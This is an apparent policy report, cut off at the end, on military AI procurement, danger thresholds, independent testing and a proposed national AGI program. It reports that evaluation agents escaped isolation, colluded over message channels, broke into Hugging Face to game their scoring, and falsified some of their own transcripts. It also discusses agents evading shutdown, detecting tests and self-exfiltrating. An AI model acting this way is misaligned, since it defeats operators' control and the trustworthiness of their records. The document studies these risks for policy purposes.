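Some security researchers worry about a much more capable system, which they call a highly autonomous cyber-capable agent, or HACCA. It could plan and carry out attacks on well-defended networks for weeks or months without human supervision. To qualify, a system must be able to do at least roughly what ten experienced hackers could do if they spent several months and up to $1 million on one operation.

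A HACCA would need offensive abilities to get through a network's defenses in many steps, avoid detection and keep its access. It would also need operational abilities to keep itself running: setting up its own computers, coordinating copies of itself, obtaining money and computing power, and escaping attempts to shut it down.

Griffin's agents need hardly any of the operational abilities, apart from coordination. The Army provides their computers and pays their bills, and it wants to be able to stop them within seconds. When an agent works secretly inside a foreign network, however, every message between it and its operators could help the other side discover the agent or work out who sent it. A spy agency therefore has a reason to prefer an agent that can operate without their help. A requirement to survive for a month without contact would be much closer to a dangerous-capability threshold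 than anything in the Griffin solicitation.

Governments have reasons to build such agents, and some attackers already use simpler ones. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign, probably sponsored by the Chinese state, in which AI agents did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work against about 30 targets.

Researchers have guessed that HACCAs might become possible between 2028 and 2030, based on older estimates that AI abilities double every seven or eight months. A very rough calculation from METR's newer figures gives a similar date. Ten people working for three months put in about 5,000 hours. Going from a 27-hour horizon to a 5,000-hour one takes seven and a half doublings, which at 3.6 months each would end in early 2029. METR's tasks do not include months of hacking against alert defenders, and accounting for that would make the date later. But a group of agents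 could divide up the work, so no single agent would need a 5,000-hour horizon.

Operators could lose control of such agents in three main ways:

- The agent may depart from what its operators intended. One sent to disrupt a military network might spread to civilian systems and shut down hospitals.
- An enemy may take over the agent, for example through the channel that its operators use to command it.
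- Several agents may interact in ways that nobody predicted, and small errors may grow into large failures.

Sok's worry about vulnerable agents is an example of the second. The kill switch could help with all of them if someone notices the problem in time and the agents cannot interfere with the switch. OpenAI's experience in July 2026 suggests neither condition is easy to meet.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

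In early July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could hack by running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, the benchmark of known software flaws on which it later tested Astra. The agents used several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal model that OpenAI described as highly persistent. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse hacking requests so that refusals would not affect the results.

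OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files within a few days, and about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

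The trouble mostly started with agents whose tasks were impossible, which the benchmark's designers had not intended. The flaws these agents had to exploit could not be exploited in the required way. Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. But they believed that the scoring system would also check how they had obtained it, so they began looking for ways to make cheating look legitimate. OpenAI had not included such a check, so simply submitting the answers would have worked.

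Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the scoring worked, and many were already confident that their tasks had no proper solution. Early accounts, including The Decoder's, had described the break-in as an attempt to steal the benchmark's solutions. Although the agents recognized that attacking another company was outside their assignment, more than 90% of the 533 that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours beforehand quickly joined in.

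The agents organized themselves to a surprising degree. One sent out hundreds of assignments, and others recruited agents that had little of their budget left for experiments likely to ruin their own results. Together they reached several goals that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have. They had not found a general way to deceive the scoring system by July 13, when Hugging Face cut off their access.

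The agents also tampered with the evidence. In about 7% of the transcripts, the recorded action differed from what the agent had done. The cases the investigators found were small tests and easy to recognize, but the investigators could not rule out that they had missed better-hidden ones. The agents' written reasoning about tampering was almost always about fooling the scoring software rather than people.

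The investigators were only partly independent. They accepted no payment, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of access to its models, set the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, six of which closely resembled ones METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh. The investigators spent six days at the company but could not question the internal model that was mainly responsible, and they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read transcripts too long for three people. Greenblatt (2026) estimates in a separate summary that Sol itself produced about 5% of the activity. The investigators write that they took care not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that they stand by their conclusions. They note that OpenAI twice invited them back and gave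 them more data when they pointed out gaps.

### Testing at full strength

Evaluators reduce a model's refusals to measure its full ability, since criminals may later find a way around those refusals. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes the evaluation as routine and the models' actions as an unintended result of trying to solve it. But with refusals reduced, the evaluation depended on isolation to keep the agents from doing harm, and the isolation failed.

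It is unclear how much the missing refusals contributed. The investigators had agreed not to examine how the behavior arose in training or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. Refusals that stop a model from writing attack code for a user might not stop it from exceeding its assignment. Astra never attacked the planted shortcut in OpenAI's later test, so a strong model does not always behave this way.

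OpenAI also reported separate incidents at two outside testing partners, in which its models reached the public internet while running with reduced safeguards. METR has documented dozens of other incidents of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies. *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) reports that researchers believe better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

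A military acceptance test would have the same problem, because a buyer who wants to know what an attack agent can do would also test it without refusals. A hard deadline would make matters worse. An officer could easily include impossible tasks by mistake, as ExploitGym did, and the agents may cheat rather than fail. The buyer might then pay for a high score that the agents earned by tampering with the test.

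The incident also suggests how the Army should interpret some of its requirements. Griffin's complete record of actions is of limited use if agents can alter it, so the Army should keep it out of their reach. A kill switch that works in seconds would have helped little during the days when agents were exchanging messages and OpenAI had not stopped them. Checking each agent separately, as Eubank said his command does, could miss a plan that is apparent only from many agents' messages.

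Sok called the incident a "reality check", mainly as a warning about what enemies could do on purpose, but he also asked companies to help secure the Army's agents. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones. An incident on a classified network would probably get an internal inquiry, and the public might never hear of it. That would provide even less access than the limited amount OpenAI allowed.

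### Whether defenders need the same skills

A supporter of Project Griffin could object that an overlap between defensive and offensive skills doesn't show that a danger threshold has become a procurement target. Network defenders have to recognize attacks and find weaknesses before an enemy does, so a capable defensive agent will score well on many tests of dangerous hacking, whatever its buyer wants it for.

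The objection is correct about skills, though it is hardly needed for Griffin because so few of the stated requirements match a danger test. It is less convincing for abilities that defenders seldom need, such as stealth or survival without operator contact. Defenders can restart an agent that breaks down, and they would usually prefer one that stops when it loses contact with its operators. If a defensive program began to require survival without contact or stealth on other people's networks, shared skills would no longer explain the requirement well.

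It is also easier to check where an agent acts than what its purpose is. The Army could fail any model that touches a machine outside a permitted list, as suggested earlier, and add a technical barrier that the agent does not control. It could then demand as much skill as it liked while limiting the harm to outsiders. Public accounts of Griffin describe responses through the Army's own security tools, which fits this approach, but they do not mention such a test.

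Changes in requirements over time would be better evidence than a single list of them. Eubank said that his command wants to "incrementally reduce the guardrails" as its agents learn. Safety frameworks do the reverse, requiring more safeguards as a model becomes more capable. The command's approach could still be reasonable, because the Army also gives soldiers more freedom as they prove themselves. But catching more intruders doesn't show that an agent will stay within its limits. The command is managing risk if it loosens guardrails because agents have passed demanding tests of restraint, but if it does so because they have become better at their jobs, it is treating capability as a reason for trust.

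Griffin and Task Force Lexington are also the programs that the Army is willing to discuss. Defensive work is easier to announce than an agent that breaks into foreign networks, and the requirements for such an agent would almost certainly be secret. The weak overlap in Griffin therefore doesn't show what the military requires of its attack agents.

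## How the Pentagon weighs risk and tests what it buys

The Army published what it wanted from Project Griffin, but most of what is known about the Pentagon's agreements with the leading AI companies became public through a lawsuit. Those agreements and the AI strategy that followed them contain more about how much risk the department will accept than about the scores it wants.

### What the 2025 contracts asked for

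In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts of up to $200 million each to develop AI agents for national security work, but its announcement did not specify the missions (Albon, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, 2025). The news site The Intercept later sued for the paperwork and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted.

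According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), the companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". This requirement is loose because a prototype has to meet only one of the three criteria. A tool that only sped up the ordering of spare parts would satisfy it.

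Under the contracts, the companies would also brief officials on how well their models performed and what future models might do. In return, the Pentagon could brief the companies on missions and threats and give them benchmark datasets based on its own uses of AI. It hoped this would lead to "iterative refinement" of the models in areas such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

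A military test could plausibly become a training target if a developer has the buyer's test data, because the developer can then train on it, deliberately or by accident. Companies also set danger thresholds for cybersecurity. However, The Intercept reports no required score in any of the four contracts. This is only weak evidence that none was required, because the government redacted the descriptions of products it later added to the contracts.

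The contracts also required the companies to provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", meaning predictions of the dangers their own future models might pose. The stated reason was that AI developers know best what is coming and could help the Pentagon avoid surprises. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest. She thinks the companies' forecasts so far have offered little evidence and have been skewed towards risks that suit them, such as an arms race.

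The Pentagon has good reason to ask developers about models that nobody else has seen. But suppliers have an incentive to understate a danger that might delay a sale and to exaggerate a foreign threat that might lead to a larger one. An independent forecast would help correct for this, but The Intercept's account does not mention one.

Two of the documents indicate that the Pentagon asked OpenAI to minimize how often its model refused military requests. The Pentagon and OpenAI both said that these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract did not include the request. Even if that is true, the drafts are the most direct sign so far that a military buyer thought a contract should reduce refusals. They do not show whether the drafters were concerned about performance or control, or which refusals they had in mind.

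A February 27, 2026 amendment to OpenAI's contract covers work on classified networks. It provides for OpenAI engineers to work alongside military staff and includes a "System Oversight" section, which the government redacted completely. The released papers for Google and xAI have no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified agreements. OpenAI says its signed agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions.

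Khlaaf had also criticized the speed of the original awards, saying in comments republished by the AI Now Institute that testing and risk assessment usually take much longer than the Pentagon had allowed. She accepted that experiments and research projects might not need them. That exception is hard to apply to the 2025 contracts, which were for prototypes, because the prototypes became the basis for tools that the Pentagon now uses on classified networks. The public record does not show how thoroughly anyone tested them before that step.

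### The January 2026 strategy

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy on January 9, 2026. In it, the Department of War (2026) tells its staff to accept that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

Hegseth's sentence openly changes how much risk the department will accept, but it does not set a risk threshold, because it gives no probability or severity. He compares two risks and decides in advance which is greater. The aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours stays the same when a competitor builds a faster aircraft, whereas under Hegseth's comparison the acceptable amount of misalignment grows whenever a rival seems to be catching up.

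Hegseth may well be right about many uses. If someone reads everything that a drafting tool writes, delaying the tool by a year probably does more harm than its occasional mistakes. But the strategy also covers agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", and the published text makes no exception for them. It also doesn't address who bears each risk. Soldiers suffer most if useful AI arrives too late, while a misaligned agent may harm civilians who had no say in its use.

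The strategy does set suppliers a measurable requirement on timing. Hegseth wants the latest models in military use within 30 days of their public release and makes this "a primary procurement criterion". Pentagon testers would therefore have about a month to find problems that arise only on military networks, unless they could start before the release. A supplier could meet this criterion with a model of any ability, although the newest models tend to be the most capable.

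Hegseth also orders the removal of "blockers" and includes "test and evaluation and certification" in the list. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he sees testing as one of the obstacles, though the wording could also mean removing whatever slows testing down. A monthly Barrier Removal Board may waive any requirement not in a statute. It is not publicly known whether the board has waived any AI tests.

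The strategy rewards speed and use. Officials must report how fast they deploy systems, how much staff use them and how they affect missions, and future funding depends mainly on use and mission effect. This only partly supports the claim that money follows a model's test scores, because an office could do well under these rules with a widely used chatbot that is mediocre at hacking.

The Pentagon's work on responsible AI is understaffed and delayed. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, summarizes an October report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten positions by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 responsible AI plan were incomplete in April. A council that should have coordinated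 the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Some of these delays began before Hegseth's strategy, so the strategy cannot be their only cause.

The division's place in the hierarchy may matter more. It belongs to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which used to report directly to the deputy secretary. According to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), the Pentagon has moved that office under the under secretary for research and engineering, and a senior official there welcomed the change because it allows faster work. The same under secretary runs the Barrier Removal Board.

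*Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, calls the urgency of American policy appropriate but questions whether the military has to choose between speed and alignment. It argues that until recently, the main limit on military AI was that models were not good enough. As they improve, the limit will increasingly be whether commanders can trust them with data, networks and authority. Delivering an AI agent quickly gains little if it then has to stay in a sandbox. CNAS adds that greater capability can make misalignment worse, because a targeting system that has learned to look for the wrong things will become better at finding them as it improves.

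### Who should decide how much risk is acceptable

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that company thresholds were never sound limits on risk, because the companies chose them without public deliberation and did not connect them to any accepted amount of harm. This contradicts the argument so far, which has treated the thresholds as reasonable safety limits that a military customer might distort.

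Their main authority is Chauncey Starr, an American engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later on commercial nuclear power, and who helped found formal risk analysis. Starr separated estimating a risk from deciding whether to accept it. Engineers can estimate how often a reactor will fail and how many people will die. Whether that number is acceptable depends on public values, and in a democracy the engineer's role ends with the estimate. Starr considered it a sign of an autocratic society when experts also make the decision.

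The public cares about how harm is distributed as well as the total number of deaths and injuries. Most people think it worse for one person to be disabled for a year than for 365 people to be disabled for a day each. Starr called this an individual value system. In his view, autocracies and military organizations give too much weight to the welfare of the group or regime, while democracies balance it against harm to individuals.

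Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of one death a year for every 10,000 people, about the same as the risks of everyday life, and a design target of one for every 100 million. If everyone in a country of 340 million were exposed, the upper limit would allow 34,000 deaths a year and the design target three or four. Engineers can calculate these figures, but deciding which one a country should tolerate takes more than engineering.

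AI companies' frameworks contain nothing comparable. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that the companies don't quantify phrases such as "large-scale catastrophe" and that they use established safety terms in new ways. A safety case, for example, is traditionally an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Google DeepMind's framework uses safety cases to help set its targets, but Khlaaf and Myers West argue that a safety case should show whether a system meets a limit society has already chosen.

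They fear that the Pentagon will accept companies' capability tests in place of its own, stricter standards. They cite Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group that studied generative AI and chose to evaluate models' general capabilities. The task force ended with the creation of a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". In their view, the safety field's methods weaken the military's, which is the reverse of the harm this inquiry began with.

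Khlaaf and Myers West call general benchmark scores a "manufactured metric" of national advantage. A country can demonstrate a nuclear weapon by exploding it, but proving that US military software is better than China's is much harder. High scores on general tests serve as a substitute for that proof, even if the tests have little to do with war. Officials may then pursue high scores because the scores seem to show which country is ahead. This is close to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people target it, except that these scores may never have measured military usefulness.

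### Safety for a specific use

In conventional engineering, safety always refers to a particular use. Aviation authorities certify specific aircraft designs, since no test could show that vehicles in general are safe. Khlaaf and Myers West give a military example from Gaza, where Israeli forces used an algorithm to estimate how many civilians were near a target. The algorithm counted mobile phones using data from nearby cell towers, so it missed phones that were switched off and children who had none. A test designed around the algorithm's purpose would probably reveal that mistake, but a general benchmark would not.

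Engineers express many such requirements as safety integrity levels, or SILs. Suppose a machine would cause a serious accident once a year without protection, and society accepts one every 5,000 years. The protection may then fail at most once in every 5,000 times it is needed, or 0.02% of the time, which is within SIL 3. The last column below gives how many trials in a row must succeed to show that the failure rate is below the upper end of each level's range. It uses the same 95% intervals as the earlier example of ten simulated attacks.

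| Level | Chance that the protection fails when needed | Reduction in risk | Trials without failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 times | 36 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 times | 368 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 times | About 3,700 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 times | About 37,000 |

By this standard, current AI agents show poor restraint. Without a clear instruction, Astra left its assigned scope in 12% of AISI's runs, which is too often even for SIL 1. With a clear instruction, it did so in 0.4% of runs, but the true rate could be as high as 1.4%, so the result supports SIL 1 but not SIL 2.

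The comparison is loose because engineers apply these levels to a whole protective function and could add a barrier outside the model. If the agent strays 0.4% of the time and the barrier fails 1% of the time, both should fail together only 0.004% of the time, which would meet SIL 4. But this assumes the two failures are independent. An agent that strays may also attack the barrier, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, and the combined failure rate could then be far higher.

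Khlaaf and Myers West are persuasive about who decides how much risk is acceptable. Even sympathetic researchers have found that companies hardly ever state how much risk they accept, and OpenAI released a Critical model without publishing a detailed Critical standard. Khlaaf and Myers West's faith in military standards is harder to reconcile with Starr's view that military organizations value risk much as autocracies do. They answer that elected representatives, regulators and experts helped set the established American limits.

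Later events have given less support to their doubts about dangerous capabilities, which they called speculative in 2025. By July 2026, models had found previously unknown flaws in major software and broken into another company's network. Khlaaf now cites such break-ins as a reason to doubt that AI companies are fit to build safeguards.

### What a use-specific test can miss

General-purpose models come with abilities their buyers did not ask for. Suppose the Army buys a model to schedule fuel deliveries. A use-specific test would check the schedules, the handling of missing data and perhaps the response to false reports from an enemy. Testers would have no obvious reason to check for hacking ability. But if the model can also break into well-defended networks, the Army has put that ability inside its own supply system, where an intruder could take over the model.

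The model might also misuse the ability without an intruder. CNAS considers misalignment most dangerous in models that are good at hacking or at AI research. A model with enough hacking skill could copy itself to outside computers, and its operators would then have few ways to change it or shut it down.

Testing a model only on its intended job may also fail to reveal what goal it has learned. CNAS describes an experiment in which an agent learned to cross an obstacle course and collect a coin that was always at the far right. When researchers moved the coin, the agent still went to the right instead of to the coin. Earlier tests could not distinguish between these two goals because both led to the same place. This matters for military systems because unfamiliar situations are common in war, and enemies would try to create more of them.

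A model may also detect that it is being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, indicated that it might be in a test more than 80% of the time in some evaluations of misalignment, compared with less than 10% for its predecessor. Misbehavior increased when Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with this awareness. If a model behaves differently when it does not detect a test, a long run of good results on realistic fuel schedules would be weaker evidence than the SIL arithmetic suggests.

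As Khlaaf and Myers West could point out, a proper hazard analysis already covers what a system might do to its surroundings, whatever its official purpose. But the analyst must know whether the scheduling model can break through a barrier before deciding how strong the barrier has to be, and a capability evaluation is the best way to find out. Khlaaf and Myers West accept that such evaluations can be useful when combined with systematic safety methods. They object to treating a general score as proof that a system is safe or fit for military use, but CNAS's argument doesn't require doing so.

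Many use-specific requirements also make good targets. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes that the Pentagon test models before awarding contracts and use the results to choose between suppliers. Its suggested measures include correct identification of objects in satellite images, compliance with rules of engagement and resistance to manipulation. A supplier might still train its model just to pass the tests, but real improvement on these measures makes a model safer to use, whereas real improvement on a hacking threshold makes it more dangerous.

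According to the memo, the Pentagon lacks standardized, enforceable safety benchmarks for AI and has relied on pilot projects led by suppliers. NSPM-11 mandated standard methods for testing, evaluation, verification and validation, but agencies have not published any.

### An independent office for testing weapons

The Pentagon has long experience of protecting testers from people who want a product to pass. Congress created the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983, after M16 rifles had malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun had failed tests. According to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025), the concerns were that the military services did not test their weapons adequately and that Congress did not get the information it needed.

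Both problems came from the services' incentives. A service that has spent years asking for a weapon does not want to report that the weapon fails. The director of DOT&E therefore reports to the defense secretary and to Congress rather than to the services that run the programs. By law, if any of the director's reports is classified or restricted, Congress must also receive a version without those restrictions.

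Operational testing also covers more than whether a weapon meets its specification. *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group POGO, explains that it should show whether a weapon will be useful in combat. An acceptance test for the Dakota's data link might only require a clear signal at 50 km. An operational test could check whether an ordinary crew can use the link while an enemy jams it. The equivalent test for a hacking agent would involve a network with alert defenders and users of average skill. This would expose many of the inflated scores that come from training to a test.

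On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported his argument that the office had redundant functions that slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected the cut to save $300 million a year. The size of the cut depends on whether one counts actual staff or authorized posts. A defense official told DefenseScoop that 94 people worked there beforehand, which implies a reduction of about half. Authorized civilian posts fell by about three-quarters, from 126 to 30.

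In a letter published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote that the number of programs the office oversaw had also fallen, from 265 to 173. Posts were cut more steeply, so the office went from about two programs per authorized civilian post to almost six. It also lost its contractors, and for about two months its staff could not access their central store of test data.

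GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff told GAO that they had more programs than before, some in fields they did not know well, and that troops were more likely to receive weapons with undocumented problems.

They also worried that the services could avoid some tests by using the middle tier of acquisition, a faster procurement route. DOT&E's formal mandate does not cover that route, and by February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 efforts on it, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

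By July 31, 2026, all of DOT&E's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website. POGO has put copies in its own archive. Warren and Norcross asked Hegseth to restore the reports and explain the decision to remove them.

DOT&E's current role in AI is hard to establish. By law, it oversees programs above certain costs and any others that the director or the defense secretary adds. It would probably oversee an AI system built into a major weapon along with the weapon. It might not oversee a general-purpose model that staff use through GenAI.mil, and even the full $200 million of one of the 2025 contracts is small for a major weapons program. GAO's summary of the cuts discusses only weapons. Warren and Norcross mention AI only to ask how the office will measure its performance on duties that AI might take over from its staff.

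DOT&E is still a useful model because it shows how much a law can protect a testing office. CAISI, which no statute establishes, lost its freedom to publish after an informal instruction. Hegseth could not abolish DOT&E that way, but he could remove most of its civilian posts with a memo. Congress responded to the cuts by requiring the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its job. The office missed a congressional deadline for reporting on the effects of the cuts and had not submitted the report by May 2026. Reporting directly to Congress helps only if the office has enough staff to do the tests and the results are released.

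DOT&E's purpose is also narrower than a safety evaluator's. It judges whether weapons are effective, suitable, survivable and lethal, and leaves elected officials and military leaders to decide whether they should exist. A weapon can fail for being too weak or unreliable, but not for being too lethal. DOT&E could report that an AI agent did not work properly if it kept straying from its assigned targets, but would have good reason to rate it excellent if it obeyed every order and could defeat any network in the test.

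## A national AGI program and proposals for keeping the two kinds of line apart

DOT&E's tests would not limit a program that set out to build the most capable AI possible, so any limits would have to come from elsewhere. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) proposed such a program. Its proposal is plainly superiority-driven and does not mention limits.

### The Commission's proposal

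Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) in 2000 to advise it on how trade with China affects national security. In November 2024, all twelve commissioners voted for the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which makes 32 recommendations. The first is to fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Commission defines AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in all cognitive domains and "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task".

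Congress would give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts, along with money for leading AI, cloud and data center companies. It would also direct the defense secretary to give "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the higher of two priority levels for defense orders. A chip supplier that could not fill all its orders on time would have to fill the DX-rated ones first.

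The recommendation sets no safety conditions, such as required tests, a named evaluator or a result that should stop the work. The chapter behind it, the USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), mentions safety as one of the arguments for keeping AI models closed.

Any system that met the Commission's definition would cross practically every capability threshold in the companies' frameworks, because a system that surpasses the best people at every task surpasses them at hacking, designing weapons and AI research. This is true even though the Commission did not copy a danger threshold into its requirement. A safety framework might still permit such a system with strong enough safeguards, but the Commission did not propose any.

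The definition would also make a poor acceptance test. Garrison Lovely points out in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* that it is unclear whether AGI has to match people or surpass the best of them. No test could cover "every task", so officials would have to choose a few. Evaluations of hacking, autonomy and AI research already exist, and officials in a hurry would probably start with those.

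No known law has created the program. Axios (2025) interviewed two commissioners about it in February 2025 and described a broad bipartisan desire to outcompete China. The Commission's next annual report gave prominence to a different initiative, on quantum technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025). The 2024 definition of AGI reappeared in March 2026 in the USCC's staff paper *Two Loops* (2026), but the paper focuses on a different problem, which a race to build one supremely capable system would not address. It argues that China could gain an advantage from the data its factories produce when they use AI, even if export controls deny it the best chips.

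Congress has taken a more cautious approach to AGI in defense legislation. Apollo Research's *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) describes the bill text that the House passed in December 2025. The bill requires the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on AI systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". The committee must plan for both adoption and risks, and consider how commanders could override such systems.

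### The argument that a race defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the reasons for racing to build artificial superintelligence are also reasons not to race. By superintelligence they mean AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, which is close to the more ambitious half of the Commission's definition. They grant two assumptions that supporters of a race need: that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and want above all to survive.

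If both assumptions are true, China or Russia would see an American project as a threat to its existence, since a decisive advantage would have to include a way around nuclear deterrence. A limited attack on data centers might then look less dangerous than waiting. Katzke and Futerman see three ways to avoid this, and doubt all of them:

- Rivals might not realize what is at stake, but in that case the United States has nobody to race.
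- The project might stay secret, but it would need huge data centers, a great deal of electricity and many staff.
- Rivals might think they can still win, but a race that close leaves nobody time for safety.

Theft creates a similar dilemma. If rivals can steal the research, the American lead disappears, and if they cannot, they have more reason to attack.

A project that avoided war could still lose control of what it built. To overwhelm every other military before they could respond, the system would have to improve so fast that there would be very little time to develop ways of controlling it. Even if it stayed under control, the few people in charge of it would have enormous power over their own country. Katzke and Futerman therefore think the system should be able to refuse an illegal order, as a soldier should. A military customer that insisted on removing every refusal would also remove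 this protection.

They model the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each side does best by doing what the other does. Both sides get 10 points if they hold back and 1 if they race. If only one side races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. (Read in the usual order, their printed table reverses the 2 and the 0, but the text makes the intended order clear.) On these numbers, a government should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. They therefore think even imperfect verification could support a treaty.

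The result depends heavily on the score of 2 for winning alone, which is so low because Katzke and Futerman expect the winner to face a war, an uncontrollable system or the end of its democracy. A government that scored winning alone at 9 would need to be 50% sure its rival would hold back before holding back itself, and one that scored it above 10 would race regardless. Katzke and Futerman also admit that verification would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or do it with much less computing power.

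The argument is weaker against people who want AI leadership but don't believe it would bring a decisive advantage. The Commission's chapter claims only that the leader in key technologies would "tip the balance of power in its favor". But that gives less reason for a crash program. The chapter found that the United States already led in advanced chips, computing power and AI models, and Lovely found no evidence in the report that China was racing to build AGI.

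Two later works extend the criticism. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) objects to the influence of nuclear analogies on AI policy.

### The case for one state-led project

Supporters could reply that the alternative to a government project is a race among companies, which may be worse. They have three good arguments.

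A government can vet staff, isolate networks and use its intelligence agencies to protect a model's weights. Companies find this difficult and expensive. However, Soviet spies obtained key information from the original Manhattan Project, and concentrating the work in one national program would give an attacker a single target.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both made some of their safety commitments depend on what rivals do. A single American project would remove the pressure they face from domestic rivals, but the Commission proposed paying several companies, not merging them. Unless Congress changed the proposal, the companies would compete for government contracts as well as for customers.

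A president could halt a government AGI project in a day, whereas in 2026 the administration had to use export controls and informal requests to delay companies' models. A project with a long lead could also pause without being overtaken. Katzke and Futerman reply that such a lead would tempt a rival to attack. Even without an attack, officials who believed that second place meant national defeat would be reluctant to stop the project.

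Some support for state control has nothing to do with beating China. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, attacks Anthropic for suggesting that regulators should block a model only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Proposing a threshold for intervention doesn't mean approving of harm below it, but Ackerman has a point about who chooses the number. Public ownership would let elected officials choose it, but if the Pentagon ran the project in secret, the public would have little more say than it has now.

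The security argument is the most convincing of the three, but a government could protect model weights without funding a race. NSPM-11 already directs agencies to help willing companies protect their weights.

### Who would set the limits

The Commission did not propose who should write the program's danger thresholds, who could stop the program, or who would see its test results. The answers would depend partly on whether the Pentagon or a civilian agency ran the program.

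| | Led by the Pentagon | Led by a civilian agency |
|---|---|---|
| Who would probably write the danger thresholds | Officials who also want to use the system | Officials who want their own project to succeed |
| Who could stop the program | The defense secretary, the president, or Congress by withholding money | The agency's head, the president, or Congress by withholding money |
| Who would see the results | Cleared staff and a few congressional committees | Perhaps more scientists and committees, though much would stay secret |
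| Main advantage | Experience with secrecy and with testing weapons | Less interest in using the system as a weapon |

Civilian control would help, because a civilian agency could avoid the NSA's double role as judge and customer of hacking models. But civilian control would not separate the two jobs by itself. The civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which took over from the Army's Manhattan Project in 1947, both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split those roles in 1974. Civilian status also did not protect CAISI, an evaluator that the White House weakened in 2026 with an informal instruction.

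The Commission's provision for long contracts would also weaken one of the few outside checks on the program. Congress normally decides on funding every year, which gives it a regular chance to end a program. Long contracts let companies plan and build data centers, but they usually make cancellation expensive. Congress could reduce this problem by releasing each year's money only after an outside evaluator had reported.

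A race would change the level of risk at which officials would stop. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, American officials think they have a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if they build it. They also see a 20% chance that China will build it if they do not, which they consider as bad as losing control. They therefore go ahead, and would do so at any risk of losing control below 20%. If an intelligence report doubled the estimate for China, that threshold would rise to 40%.

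Such estimates can be badly wrong. Lovely recalls the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American officials and politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. Later intelligence showed that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles and the United States had dozens. The physicist Arthur Compton refused to let the danger from an enemy determine how much risk to take with the first atomic test. He said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk destroying humanity. A danger threshold for an AGI program would also need to be independent of the latest estimate of China's progress.

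### Written limits for private hacking

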